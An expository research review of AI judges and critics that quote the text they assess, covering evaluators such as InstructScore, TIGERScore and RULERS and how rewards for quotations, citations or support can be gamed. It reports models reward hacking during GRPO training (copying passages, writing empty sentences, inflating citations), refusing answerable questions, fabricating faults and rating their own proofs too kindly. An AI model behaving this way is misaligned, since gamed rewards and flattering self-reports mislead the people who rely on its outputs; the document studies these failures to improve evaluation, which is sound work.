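When the full text is visible, a reader has the advantage of being able to check what surrounds a quotation. A judge in consultancy could not find the passages that a dishonest consultant had left out, but anyone with the program in front of them can see the line that protects the assignment to `R[prev_node]`. With a long response, though, many people won't look. Someone who asks an AI judge to review a 50-page contract may read only the clauses it quotes, and is then in much the same position as a debate judge who can't open the story.

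## Judges and critics that quote the text they assess

The debate judges who gained most from quotations couldn't read the story. Several other evaluators can read the whole text, as AI judges usually can, and point to the words they criticise. Many of the early ones assess machine translation, where human reviewers already marked individual errors and labelled each as minor or major.

A translation evaluator can mark an error in three ways. It can copy the wrong words, give the positions of their first and last characters, or write out the whole translation with tags around the error. Copied words are easy to read but ambiguous if they occur twice in the sentence. Character positions are unambiguous, but a program can't tell a wrong position from a right one, and sentence numbers have the same weakness. Tags avoid both problems, because a program can strip them out and compare what remains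 with the original translation. However, the evaluator has to reproduce the entire text, which takes few tokens for a sentence but many for a long response.

### InstructScore's two counts

In *INSTRUCTSCORE*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model to compare a translation with a reference translation and list up to five errors. For each error, the model gives the type, location, severity and an explanation. The location is normally a quotation from the translation. The translation loses one point for each minor error and five for each major error. To create the training data, they had GPT-4 insert errors into about 10,000 sentences and explain each error.

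The trained model's reports had faults of their own, and Xu and colleagues sorted these into categories that keep invented text apart from invented faults. They then had GPT-4 check how often each problem occurred:

| Problem in the report | Frequency (%) |
|---|---|
| The location field quotes words that are not in the translation | 8.2 |
| The explanation refers to words that are not in the translation | 4.5 |
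| The location does not match the explanation | 1.2 |
| The alleged error is not an error | 2.3 |
| The severity label is wrong | 27.6 |

In one report, the evaluator objected that a translation had added the phrase "whole family loves reading". The translation said "family love reading", and the longer phrase came from the reference, which the evaluator had confused with the translation. A judge that compares two responses could make the same mistake, and searching for the quotation in the response it was attributed to would expose the error.

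In the slides *Unsupervised and Explainable Text Generation Evaluation*, Li, one of the paper's co-authors, gives an example of an invented fault. The evaluator quotes "Zhejiang University" from a translation and says this is the wrong institution, although the reference names the same university.

### Training InstructScore against its own mistakes

Xu and colleagues next trained the model on its own best reports. They took 2,000 machine translations from Chinese to English and sampled eight reports for each. GPT-4 answered questions about every alleged error, including whether the quoted words were in the translation and whether they were wrong. The researchers kept the 4,777 reports with the highest scores and fine-tuned the model on them. Like GRPO, this procedure favours the better of several outputs for the same input, but it only trains the model to imitate good reports, not to avoid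 bad ones.

A report's score was the share of its fields that GPT-4 found correct. A quoted location that wasn't in the translation invalidated one field, while an alleged error that wasn't an error invalidated all four fields of its entry. In a report with four entries (16 fields), one invented location reduces the score to 15/16 and one invented error reduces it to 12/16. A reward for verified quotations reverses this weighting, because it penalises the invented location but gives the invented error full credit if its quotation is accurate.

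The researchers had three graduate students rate reports on 100 translations before and after this training. The average share of correct fields rose from 77.3 to 87.9 per cent. All three raters saw an improvement, but its size ranged from 3 to 19 points. Agreement among them was only moderate, at 0.388 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

According to Li's slides, the number of false positives also fell, from 22 to 11 across 100 examples. Recall of the errors that people had marked rose slightly, from 82.4 to 85.6 per cent, so the model doesn't seem to have reduced false positives simply by flagging fewer errors.

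The count of 22 also suggests that GPT-4 missed some invented faults. Each report has at most five entries, so 22 invented faults in 100 reports are at least 4.4 per cent of the entries, roughly twice GPT-4's figure of 2.3 per cent. The comparison is rough because the two counts come from different samples.

These results show that training can reduce invented faults, but not that checking quotations does so. The feedback tested directly for invented faults, as well as for missing locations, inconsistent explanations and wrong severity labels. GPT-4 also had a reference translation to compare against. A condolence letter or a piece of advice usually has no such reference, and it is much harder to decide whether an alleged fault is real.

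### TIGERScore's false explanations

In *TIGERScore*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2023) checked error locations earlier, when they prepared the training data. Their evaluator works without a reference text, as AI judges usually do. It lists errors in translations, summaries, answers, mathematical solutions and stories, and gives each error a location, category, explanation and penalty between 0.5 and 5 points.

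GPT-4 wrote the training examples, this time with access to reference texts. The researchers removed examples that had invented or mismatched error locations, had illogical severity labels, relied on the reference to justify a complaint, or were badly formatted or too long. These filters removed about 35 per cent of the data. GPT-4 then judged whether the remaining analyses were reasonable, which removed about another 15 per cent and left 42,484 examples.

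The model therefore learned from data in which the locations had passed a check. It still produced many false explanations. Human experts read 50 of its analyses for each of seven tasks and marked every alleged error whose explanation was hallucinated or illogical. In a separate test, the 13-billion-parameter version assessed the reference texts themselves, which are supposed to be free of errors. The percentages here are calculated from the paper's figures:

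| Task | Alleged errors rated | Faulty explanations (%) | Reference texts in which the model alleged an error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 105 | 33.3 | 52.0 |
| Translation | 79 | 31.6 | 79.0 |
| Text written from data | 40 | 52.5 | 77.0 |
| Long answers to questions | 61 | 31.1 | 5.5 |
| Mathematics | 65 | 40.0 | 74.7 |
| Following instructions | 14 | 64.3 | 13.6 |
| Stories | 95 | 30.5 | 54.0 |
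| All tasks | 459 | 35.7 | 50.8 |

Some of the complaints about reference texts may be fair. A reference summary or translation can have small flaws, and 97 per cent of the summaries lost fewer than two points. But the model must have fabricated most of its complaints about the mathematics solutions. The reference solutions to these school-level problems are nearly always correct, yet the model reported an error in three-quarters of them, and every solution it marked down lost at least two points.

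Following instructions is the task closest to what an AI judge normally assesses. On this task, the evaluator alleged only 14 errors in 50 outputs, but nine of the 14 explanations were faulty. The sample is small, but it shows that an evaluator that alleges few errors can still explain them incorrectly.

Jiang and colleagues' headline figure is that 70.8 per cent of the explanations are accurate, but this is the share of analyses that the experts rated at least three out of five overall. When the experts assessed each alleged error separately, they found 64.3 per cent of the explanations sound. GPT-4 checked a smaller set of analyses for hallucinations or factual mistakes and found none in 89.28 per cent of them. The samples and questions differ, but a developer who relied on GPT-4's check alone would have thought much better of this evaluator than the human experts did.

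It is unclear how much the location filter helped, because the paper doesn't test a model trained on examples with invented locations left in. Its ablations, which retrain the model with one ingredient changed, compare real with synthetic data and training on one task with training on several. The result does show that removing invented locations from the training data isn't enough to prevent false explanations.

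### Blaming the wrong passage

An evaluator can also point to real words that have nothing to do with the error. *SummExecEdit* (2024), a benchmark of factual errors in summaries, includes an analysis of 350 explanations that human annotators had marked as wrong or only partly right:

| Main problem with the explanation | Share (%) |
|---|---|
| It blames an unrelated part of the summary or document | 45.4 |
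| It finds the real error but adds irrelevant complaints | 28.9 |
| It complains about missing details instead of a factual error | 15.4 |
| It is vague or incomplete | 10.3 |

None of these categories consists of invented text, so a string search would probably catch few of the failures. Requiring a quotation would at least show readers which passage the explanation is criticising, and it might make vague explanations clearer. The percentages are shares of bad explanations, so they don't indicate how often models explain errors badly.

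The analysis also found that different models tended to make similar mistakes on the same document and summary. If judges do too, asking a second model whether a criticism is sound will be less reliable than it seems, because the second model may pick the same wrong passage.

### Quoting without a reward for accuracy

In 2024, OpenAI presented CriticGPT, which looked for bugs in code written by ChatGPT and attached its comments to passages quoted from the code. It found more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. When OpenAI adjusted it to report more problems, CriticGPT found more real bugs but also reported more nonexistent ones. People working with CriticGPT reported fewer nonexistent bugs than it did alone.

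RM-R1, one of the judges whose critiques often failed to match human reasons, comes close to the first step of the quotation proposal. Its prompt for general conversation instructs it to put quotations between tags that name the response they come from, so a program could easily extract and check them. However, its reinforcement learning rewards only the verdict.

### RULERS and its evidence rules

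*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes RULERS, a system that scores a text against a rubric, a written description of what earns each score. A program checks the judge's quotations. The judges are ordinary models that the researchers prompt but don't train, so the system has the proposal's quoting and checking steps without the reward.

RULERS works in three stages. In the first, a language model converts the rubric into a checklist of 20 items grouped into three or four traits, such as organisation and language. The system uses the same checklist for every text, so the judge can't reinterpret the rubric each time.

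In the second stage, a program numbers the text's sentences and paragraphs. The judge marks each checklist item 0 if the quality is absent, 1 if it is partly present and 2 if it is clearly present, and quotes evidence. For a trait with n items and marks d₁ to dₙ, the program calculates

```
μ = (d₁ + d₂ + ... + dₙ) / 2n
```

and converts μ to the trait's scale. If five items receive 2, 2, 2, 1 and 1, μ is 8/10, which corresponds to 5 on a scale from 1 to 6.

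In the third stage, a statistical model converts the trait scores and a few other signals into a final score. The model is fitted to 200 human-scored texts, so it corrects for judges that are consistently harsher or more generous than people.

The kind of evidence depends on the checklist item:

| Kind of criterion | What the judge supplies | What the program checks |
|---|---|---|
| Local, such as a claim or a grammar error | A quotation from one sentence | The words are in that sentence |
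| Spread over a passage, such as the development of an argument | A passage from a paragraph, with a supporting quotation | The words are in that paragraph |
| About the whole text, such as tone or flow | A short diagnosis with supporting passages | The supporting passages are in the text |
| Hard to support with words from the text, such as a subjective preference | A decision with lower confidence, or a request for human review | No quotation is required |

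These rules are one way to handle faults that no quotation can show, and they also indicate how common such faults are. Hong and colleagues converted each rubric three times. On average, 6 of the 20 items in the main essay rubric called for a quotation from a single sentence, 7 concerned passages and 7 concerned the whole text. A rule that demanded one short quotation for every criticism would therefore suit less than a third of the essay checklist. For summaries, about 12 items called for a quotation from a single sentence, though the number varied widely between conversions.

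When a criterion concerns the whole text, the program can confirm that the quoted passages appear in it, but not that the judge's diagnosis is correct. In a worked example, the judge calls the progression of a student's essay formulaic and quotes two phrases as support, including "for a few different reasons". The phrase is in the essay, but a reader still has to decide whether the progression is formulaic.

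The judge quotes "I think that you should defineatly join the Saegoing Cowboys" from the same essay, keeping both misspellings, as evidence that the student takes a clear position. It rates the student's control of grammar and spelling as partial and quotes "oppurtunity of a lifetime". All eight pieces of evidence pass the check, and the final score of 4 out of 6 matches the human score.

Most of these quotations justify credit rather than criticism. The instructions require clear support for a mark of 2, while a mark of 0 means that the judge found nothing to quote. The misspelled "oppurtunity" is an exception, since the quoted words contain the fault. The check therefore protects better against invented praise than against invented criticism. If a judge wrongly gives an essay 0 on its use of evidence from the source, it has falsely claimed an omission, and a program has no quotation to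 reject.

It is also unclear whether a failed quotation affects the score. Hong and colleagues list the number of invalid quotations among the signals available to the third stage, but it isn't among the eight inputs in the worked example. Those are four trait scores, a measure of the essay's length, the judge's confidence, its uncertainty and an indicator for ties.

### How well RULERS agreed with human scores

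Hong and colleagues tested RULERS on two collections of student essays, a set of summaries and a set of short texts written from structured data. The judges were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two sizes of Llama 3.1. The researchers measured agreement with human scores by quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones and is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement.

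RULERS had the highest agreement in 14 of the 16 combinations of judge and dataset. In the other two, Llama models were scoring summaries, and another checklist method did better. These judges date from 2024, and newer models might benefit more or less from so much structure.

The next table shows the results for GPT-4o mini. "Direct scoring" means that the judge read the rubric and gave one score. "Adjusted" means that the researchers also corrected this score with a model fitted to 200 human-scored texts, as they did for RULERS:

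| Texts | Direct scoring | Direct scoring, adjusted | RULERS without evidence | Full RULERS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays (ASAP 2.0) | 0.458 | 0.541 | 0.683 | 0.708 |
| Essays by learners of English (DREsS) | 0.240 | 0.345 | 0.509 | 0.529 |
| Summaries (SummHF) | 0.328 | 0.366 | 0.374 | 0.398 |
| Texts written from data (WebNLG) | 0.492 | 0.561 | 0.561 | 0.614 |

On the essays, most of the gain remains when the evidence is removed. The locked checklist probably explains some of it, and text length may explain some too. The worked example shows RULERS using length to calculate the final score, while adjusted direct scoring used only the judge's score. Longer school essays tend to earn higher marks, and the gap between RULERS and adjusted direct scoring is much larger on the two sets of essays than on the other texts.

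### What removing the evidence changed

The version without evidence keeps the checklist and the final adjustment but doesn't ask for quotations or check them. Its agreement with human scores is lower on all four datasets, by 0.020 to 0.052. On three of them, the drop is smaller than that version's standard error, which measures how much the result would vary with a different sample of texts. On WebNLG, the drop is about 1.6 times the standard error. Four small drops suggest that evidence helps a little, but none is convincing by itself.

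Hong and colleagues also removed the other two parts of the system, one at a time. Letting the judge reinterpret the rubric for each text lowered agreement by 0.024 to 0.066. Skipping the step that matches the final scores to the spread of human scores lowered it by 0.038 to 0.110. Removing evidence had the smallest effect on every dataset.

The test can't separate the effect of quoting from the effect of checking the quotations, because it removes both at once. A version that required quotations but didn't check them would help to show which of the two matters.

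Agreement with human scores also doesn't measure fabrication because, like a verdict-only reward, it doesn't depend on the reasons for a score. Quotations could substantially reduce fabricated criticism without changing the scores, or improve the scores without making the criticisms more truthful. Hong and colleagues define a measure of auditability, the share of evidence that passes its check, but the only pass rate they report is the eight out of eight in the worked example.

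Evidence also has benefits that the kappa does not measure. For example, a teacher who disagrees with a score can look at the quoted sentence and see what the judge relied on. The extra token use is moderate. With GPT-4o mini, RULERS used about 4,800 tokens for each ASAP essay, compared with about 1,400 for direct scoring, though the checklist decisions account for part of the difference.

### A direct test

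None of these experiments isolates the effect of rewarding a judge for verified quotations. InstructScore's training comes closest, but its feedback also penalised invented faults.

A direct test would train two copies of the same judge on the same examples and reward only one for verified quotations. Both would then assess responses that people had checked and found free of faults, much as TIGERScore assessed reference texts. Any fault a judge alleged would be fabricated, apart from the few that people had missed, and reviewers could sort the complaints into those that invented text and those that invented a fault in real text. They would have to include complaints without quotations, since a judge might otherwise appear to improve by paraphrasing its fabrications instead of quoting them. The test would also need faulty responses, to show whether the judge had simply stopped criticising.

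The benefit of checking quotations would probably depend on how often the judge already misquotes. In InstructScore's reports, GPT-4 found quoted locations missing from the translation more than three times as often as it found alleged errors that weren't errors. A string search could catch much of such an evaluator's fabrication, but it would find far less in critiques by a current model that copies almost perfectly.

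## How accurate quotations can still mislead or be gamed

A judge that quotes a response word for word can still criticise it unfairly. Suppose a user asks, "Can I clean my kitchen worktop with vinegar, and does it kill germs?" The response reads, "Vinegar is a cheap and effective cleaner for most kitchen surfaces. Do not use it on marble or other natural stone, because the acid damages the surface. Never mix it with bleach, since the two together give off chlorine gas. On laminate, use equal parts vinegar and water, and wipe the surface with plain water afterwards." This advice is sound, but it doesn't answer the question about germs.

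The judge makes three criticisms:

| Quotation | Complaint | Problem with the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| "Vinegar is a cheap and effective cleaner for most kitchen surfaces." | encourages people to use it on marble | The next sentence warns against this |
| "the two together give off chlorine gas" | is false, because the mixture is harmless | The mixture does give off chlorine gas |
| "with plain water afterwards" | shows that the advice is badly researched | The phrase has nothing to do with research |

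The program finds all three quotations, so quote validity and quote coverage are both 100 per cent. If the verdict is right, the critique earns the full reward under V × c, even though every complaint in it is unfair and it misses the one real fault. If the judge had added, without a quotation, that the response ignores germs, quote coverage would have dropped to 75 per cent.

The first row shows a *selective quotation*, an accurate quotation that misleads because of what it leaves out. Having the judge cite sentence numbers wouldn't prevent this, because the judge quoted a whole sentence and left out the next one. The other two rows show *non-supporting quotations*, which don't back up the criticism attached to them. One is attached to an invented fault, and the other is a generic phrase that would fit almost any complaint.

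A judge could also quote the entire response and call it confusing. That quotation leaves nothing out, but it doesn't show where the fault is. At just over 300 characters, it would fall within FullCite's upper limit of 512.

### Words and their context

Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, compared answers ranging from bare search extracts to free prose. One type, the quoted answer, consists almost entirely of quotations from sources. The quotations must be word for word, clearly marked, and faithful to their original context. A string search can confirm the wording, so the reader need only check the context.

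The systems that selected quotations first and wrote from them all scored between 95 and 100 per cent on citation precision, the share of citations that support at least one claim in their sentence. This measure is lenient, because a citation can support one claim in a sentence and still mislead about the rest. GopherCite's researchers had a similar worry about quoting one study and leaving out the failed replications.

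Readers have more to check in a critique than in a quoted answer, where the quotation itself contains the claim. In these answers, 82 per cent of the words were inside quotation marks. A judge writing a critique states its complaint in its own words, so the reader has to check both the complaint and the context of the quotation.

### Recognising both sides and choosing one

A judge may quote selectively because it overlooked the qualifying sentence, or because it saw the sentence and disregarded it. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) tested whether models recognise mixed evidence when they give one-sided verdicts on factual claims.

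The judges received a claim with evidence that human annotators had collected. They could answer that the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, is conflicting, or is insufficient. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about people with lung disease who wear N95 masks for long periods. A panel of three models answered "refutes", with an average confidence of 0.96.

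On 150 claims that the benchmark labels as conflicting, four newer judges often chose one side:

| Judge | Chose one side (%) |
|---|---|
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.0 |

The original instructions described conflicting evidence in detail and gave three worked examples. When Xu replaced the instructions with only a list of the four labels, the rates rose to between 59 and 64 per cent.

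Xu then asked each judge, in a fresh conversation, whether the same evidence contained both support and refutation. The judge had to quote a passage for each side. GPT-5.6 Terra quoted both sides in 29 of the 44 cases where it had earlier chosen one side, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 28 of 45. When the evidence was one-sided and they had judged the claim correctly, Terra reported a conflict 7.5 per cent of the time and Sonnet 11.6 per cent. The test didn't work for the other two judges, which often failed to report a conflict even where their own verdict had been "conflicting".

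So these two judges could find the contrary evidence when asked, though this doesn't prove they had noticed it while reaching their verdicts. In a more direct test, Xu had the judges list the evidence on each side and then give a verdict with the list in front of them. GPT-5.6 Terra still chose one side on 27 of the conflicting claims, and for 18 of these it had listed evidence against its own verdict.

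Making the lists reduced one-sided verdicts for three of the four judges. GPT-5.6 Terra made 17 fewer one-sided verdicts on the conflicting claims, but it also made 11 more false reports of conflict on the other claims.

All these rates depend on the benchmark's labels, which may not be reliable. Xu began a human review, but the two reviewers never both judged the same claim to be conflicting in the first 20 they checked. Some of the judges' "errors" may be defensible readings of the evidence.

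The experiment tested verdicts on claims rather than critiques, but it suggests that a judge could quote the warning about marble when asked and still claim that the response encourages people to clean marble with vinegar. Requiring the judge to quote both sides would show readers the warning, but it might not change the judge's criticism.

### Why a reward for support favours copying

Training can make these problems worse if the reward is easier to earn by copying than by making a sound point. *Copying Is Not Grounding* shows how this happens in models that answer questions from retrieved passages. A second model, the checker, decides whether the passages support each sentence of an answer. The reward R is the share of sentences the checker accepts.

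The researchers call a sentence *copied* if at least half its words belong to runs of five or more words taken verbatim from the passages. They call the rest *authored*. The reward can then be written as

```
R = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a)
```

Here s_a is the share of authored sentences that the checker accepts, s_c is the same share for copied sentences, and ρ is the proportion of the answer's sentences that are copied. The formula rearranges the weighted average ρs_c + (1 − ρ)s_a. The first term, s_a, is the reward the answer would get if the model wrote every sentence itself. The second term is the extra reward a copied sentence gets on average, s_c − s_a, multiplied by the proportion of sentences that are copied.

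Before training, the checker rejected 15.3 per cent of the authored sentences that Qwen3.5-9B wrote on ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, but only 4.2 per cent of the copied ones. The acceptance rates are therefore 0.847 for authored sentences (s_a) and 0.958 for copied ones (s_c), a difference of 0.111. An answer with one copied sentence in five would earn 0.869 on average, and an answer with four in five would earn 0.936, even though the model's own sentences are no more reliable.

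In a separate collection of answers, human labellers found errors in 12.2 per cent of authored sentences and 1.9 per cent of copied ones, so the difference isn't just a quirk of the checker. Copying is safer, but a copied sentence is reliable because of its source, so its accuracy is weak evidence of whether the model can support its own claims.

### What training did with that incentive

The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on this reward with GRPO and with several variations. The table gives the results on ASQA:

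| Training | Answer length (words) | Words copied (%) | Refusals (%) | Empty sentences (%) | Reference answers found (%) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5 | 38.8 | 6.1 | 21.5 | 45.5 | 87.1 |
| GRPO | 13.7 | 72.8 | 0.0 | 18.1 | 27.6 | 98.9 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 60.0 | 39.2 | 14.7 | 28.5 | 41.8 | 92.3 |
| GRPO with a copy penalty | 36.9 | 11.8 | 64.5 | 67.4 | 20.2 | 92.0 |
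| Sentence-level credit | 80.9 | 28.6 | 0.2 | 10.9 | 44.9 | not reported |

With plain GRPO, the reward rose from 87.1 to 98.9 while the answers got worse. The share of copied words rose from 38.8 to 72.8 per cent, and the average answer shrank from 74 words to 14. By the end of training, 81 per cent of answers contained no sentence the model had written itself, and the answers included far fewer of the facts the benchmark tests for.

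Copying alone can't explain a reward that high. At the rates before training, even an answer made entirely of copied sentences would earn only 0.958 on average. The model probably also learned to pick shorter and safer passages.

The KL penalty discourages a model from drifting from its behaviour before training. With this penalty, copying stayed near its original level, but the answers became somewhat shorter and emptier, and refusals more than doubled. An empty sentence is one the checker would accept given only the question, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song.

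The copy penalty subtracted an amount proportional to the share of copied words, set so that a copied sentence would earn no more than an authored one. Copying fell to 11.8 per cent, but 67.4 per cent of the supported authored sentences were empty, and the model declined 64.5 per cent of the questions. Across all the models and question sets tested with this penalty, nearly half of the refusals were unjustified, because the passages answered the question at least partly. For example, when a user asked what Linux is and why it is popular, the model replied that the passages didn't contain the answer, although they described Linux as an operating system and explained its popularity for web hosting.

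A smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, learned to write the empty sentences without any penalty that encouraged them. After plain GRPO training, its most frequent sentences were "A film was made." and "A song was released." It earned a reward of 99.8 but gave almost none of the reference answers. Only 4.6 per cent of its words were copied, so a developer who checked only for copying would have missed this failure.

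### Credit for each sentence

The researchers' own method gives a sentence credit only if the model wrote it rather than copied it, the passages support it, and the question alone does not support it. The credit increases with the checker's confidence. The training program then compares each sentence with every other sentence in the group's eight answers to give it its own advantage.

The paper illustrates the difference with two answers of three sentences each. Both contain two supported sentences of their own, but the third sentence is copied in the first answer and unsupported in the second. The ordinary rewards are 1 and 2/3, so GRPO gives every sentence in the first answer an advantage of +1 and every sentence in the second −1. This makes the copied sentence more likely and the second answer's two good sentences less likely. If each good sentence earns full credit under the new method,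 all four get +0.71, and the copied and unsupported ones get −1.41.

The researchers tested four models on five sets of questions. In all 20 combinations, models trained this way copied less and refused less often. The error rate of their authored sentences fell by 38 per cent at the median, and the number of supported authored sentences rose by 46 per cent. People who checked sentences from Llama-3.1-8B found 33.2 per cent unsupported before training and 24.8 per cent after.

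The method doesn't reward a model for declining when it should. The trained models answered most of the questions that the untrained ones had rightly refused, and a judge usually preferred the refusal. The method also counts a close paraphrase as authored, although the researchers found no sign that models exploited this.

Scoring sentences separately was not enough by itself, since a version without the tests for copying and emptiness copied more than the untrained model in every combination. Giving each criticism in a critique its own advantage also wouldn't be enough if the test accepts unsound complaints.

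### Applying this to critiques

That experiment included no critiques, so applying it to judges is an inference, but the formula carries over easily. Suppose a criticism earns 1 with a verified quotation and 0 without one, and quoted criticisms take the place of copied sentences. Then s_c is 1, s_a is 0, and R equals ρ, the quote coverage. The extra reward for quoting is 1 rather than 0.111, whether or not the criticism is sound.

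The developer wants more quoting, so a rise in ρ isn't a failure in the way that copied answers were. But the other shortcuts probably have counterparts in critiques. An empty sentence resembles a vague complaint such as "this could be clearer", which a judge could pair with a passage from any response. A refusal resembles a critique that makes one safe criticism and stops.

Unlike the faithfulness reward, a judge's reward normally also depends on the verdict, so a judge can't earn the full reward with empty critiques if they lead it to choose the wrong response. But this doesn't protect against empty critiques in groups where every verdict is right.

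The penalty for copying doesn't apply here, since the rule requires the judge to copy. To give the equivalent of sentence-level credit, a developer would have to reward the judge's complaint about the quotation, and a string search can't assess that complaint.

### More citations without better answers

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained Qwen3-8B to produce the outward signs of legal expertise. The reward combined the number of citations, the amount of legal jargon and the length of the answer, with weights of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3, and did not depend on whether the answer was correct.

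After GRPO training, citation patterns per answer rose about tenfold on average, from 0.056 to 0.609. Jargon rose about as sharply, and answers grew from 107 words to 193. Accuracy on 320 yes-or-no legal questions fell from 50.0 to 7.2 per cent, almost entirely because the model stopped giving a final answer in the required form.

That collapse may have happened because the program cut many responses off before the answer. The model had to put its answer last, within a limit of 256 tokens, while the reward encouraged it to write more than would fit. Sahoo and Shenk say they can't yet tell whether this happened or the model learned not to commit to an answer, and they trained only one model once. It's also hard to attribute the increase in citations to the citation reward alone, since longer responses have more room for them.

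Sahoo and Shenk's audit of the citations is more relevant to quotation checking. In a smaller test of 84 questions, a program extracted 12 case names from the trained model's answers. All 12 passed a structural check, which required only that each party's name have at least three letters. "Boxx v. Long" appeared five times, which they take as a sign that the model was repeating a memorised pattern. Some of the others may be real case names that the program shortened. Sahoo and Shenk recommend rewarding only citations that a legal database can confirm.

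Searching the response for the quoted words is a much stronger check than judging whether a quotation looks plausible, because the search would reject a plausible but invented passage. But finding the words doesn't show that they support the judge's criticism, just as finding a legal case in a database doesn't show that the case helps the argument.

### Staying silent about faults that are hard to quote

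In *From Refuse to Richness* (2026), Wang, Yang and colleagues studied a reward that penalises unsupported claims but not missing information. An answer earned 1 if it contained no unsupported or contradictory sentence, and 0 otherwise. They also measured how well each answer covered a checklist of points that a good answer to that question should include.

| Model and training | Fully supported answers (%) | Checklist score (0–100) | Factual claims per answer |
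|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 21.4 | 45.9 | 16.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, reward for support only | 41.2 | 33.4 | 11.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, before training | 20.6 | 36.4 | 19.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, reward for support only | 51.2 | 16.3 | 8.6 |

Both models became more reliable partly by saying less. Rewarding only the checklist had the opposite effect on Qwen3-4B. Its checklist score rose to 54.6, but only 9.7 per cent of its answers were fully supported. A mixed reward improved both measures for both models, though support rose less than with the support-only reward. The mixed reward gave a weight of 0.5 to support, 0.4 to the checklist and 0.1 to being preferred to the untrained model's answer.

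A judge rewarded for quotations has a similar reason to leave out faults that it can't easily quote. In the vinegar example, mentioning germs lowers the judge's coverage, while leaving them out doesn't reduce its reward as long as the verdict is right. This too is an inference about critiques from evidence about answers, but RULERS' essay checklist suggests that hard-to-quote faults are common.

Letting the judge quote the user's question reduces this pressure for some omissions. A checklist like the one Wang and colleagues used could reduce it further by listing the faults that a good critique of each response should mention. A person or a model would have to write these lists, so the reward would lose much of the advantage of a string search, which takes little work or computation.

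### Whether a visible quotation makes bad criticism easier to catch

A supporter of the quotation rule can accept all of this and still argue that even a bad criticism is better with a quotation, because the reader knows which words the judge means and can see more quickly that the complaint is wrong.

Worledge and colleagues offer some evidence for the first part of this reply. Their study timed 31 annotators as they decided whether the cited sources supported each sentence in answers to 480 questions. Paraphrasing a quoted answer made checking take more than 40 per cent longer. When a model wrote the answer first and a program matched it with sources afterwards, checking a sentence took about three times as long as checking a quoted one.

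These people were checking whether a source contained certain information, which is easy when the words match. The reader of a critique also has to decide whether the complaint is right, and a quotation only sometimes helps with that. In the vinegar example, a reader who finds the first quotation will see the warning about marble right after it. The third complaint looks weak as soon as the reader sees the phrase it relies on. The second quotation leads the reader to the disputed claim, but a reader who doesn't know that mixing vinegar and bleach produces chlorine gas still can't tell who is right. Such a reader might even trust the judge more because it quoted accurately.

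Looking up a quotation in the response is most useful when the response is short, the reader has it open, and the quoted passage or the text around it settles the matter. It is less useful when a qualification comes 30 pages later in a long contract, or when the reader can't assess a technical claim. It doesn't help at all when a critique leaves out the most serious fault, because the reader has nothing to look up.

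Quotations can make a bad complaint easier to detect, but this helps in training only if a person or a second model checks the complaint and the result changes the reward. During GRPO training, a program processes thousands of critiques and rewards the quotations that match, usually without anyone reading them. A complaint that a reader would dismiss in seconds gets the same reward as a sound one if its quotation matches, and by the time someone notices the pattern, the judge has already learned it.

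## Checking whether a quotation supports the criticism

In the vinegar example, the judge based its complaint about marble on the sentence about "most kitchen surfaces", and the string search verified that quotation although the next sentence warns against using vinegar on marble. Researchers have tried or proposed several further checks, some on critics and some on models that cite sources:

| Check | What goes in | What comes out |
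|---|---|---|
| Support check | The full response, the criticism and its quotation | A ruling on whether the criticism is sound |
| Comparison with human reasons | The critique and reasons written by annotators | The share of those reasons that the critique gives |
| Deletion or repair | The response with the quoted passage removed or corrected | Whether the judge changes its verdict |
| Opposing critic | The response and the criticism | A passage that counts against the criticism, and a ruling |
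| Revision | The response, the critique and a revised response | A score for how much the critique helped |

### A second model that rules on the complaint

The most direct remedy is the support check, and its main precedent comes from mathematics. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a judge of written proofs, which they call a verifier. Experts had scored each proof 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it had minor errors, and 0 if it had a fatal one. The verifier described the faults it found and then predicted the score. With s for the experts' score and s′ for the prediction, its reward was

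```
R = R_format × (1 − |s′ − s|)
```

where R_format is 1 if the output follows the required format and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the experts gave a proof 0 because its third step divides by zero. A verifier that also gives 0, but blames an error in step five that doesn't exist, earns the full reward. To close this gap, the researchers had experts grade a set of the verifier's analyses, again as 0, 0.5 or 1. They asked whether the alleged faults existed and whether those faults justified the predicted score. A second model, the *meta-verifier*, learned to predict these grades, and its own grade R_meta became a third factor:

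```
R = R_format × (1 − |s′ − s|) × R_meta
```

If the meta-verifier gives the analysis 0, the verifier that blamed step five now receives no reward. After this training, the average grade of the verifier's analyses on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its predicted scores stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier that assigned those grades had also supplied the reward, so some of the gain may come from the verifier learning to write analyses that the meta-verifier grades highly. A second grader or a panel of experts would have been a better test.

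For a judge that quotes, the matching formula is V × c × M, where M is the support check's grade. The vinegar critique has a correct verdict (V = 1) and full quote coverage (c = 1), so it would earn 1 without M. A reliable support check would grade all three complaints as unfair, so M would be 0 and the critique would earn nothing. The check needs the whole response, because a model that sees only the quoted sentence could misread "most kitchen surfaces" as including marble.

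A judge shouldn't do this check on its own critique. When Shao and colleagues had their proof-writing model assess its own proofs, it tended to rate them correct even where the verifier easily found flaws. They then based 0.24 of the model's reward on honest self-assessment and 0.76 on the proof. Under this scheme, a worthless proof gets 0.24 if the self-assessment describes its flaws accurately and 0 if it rates the proof perfect.

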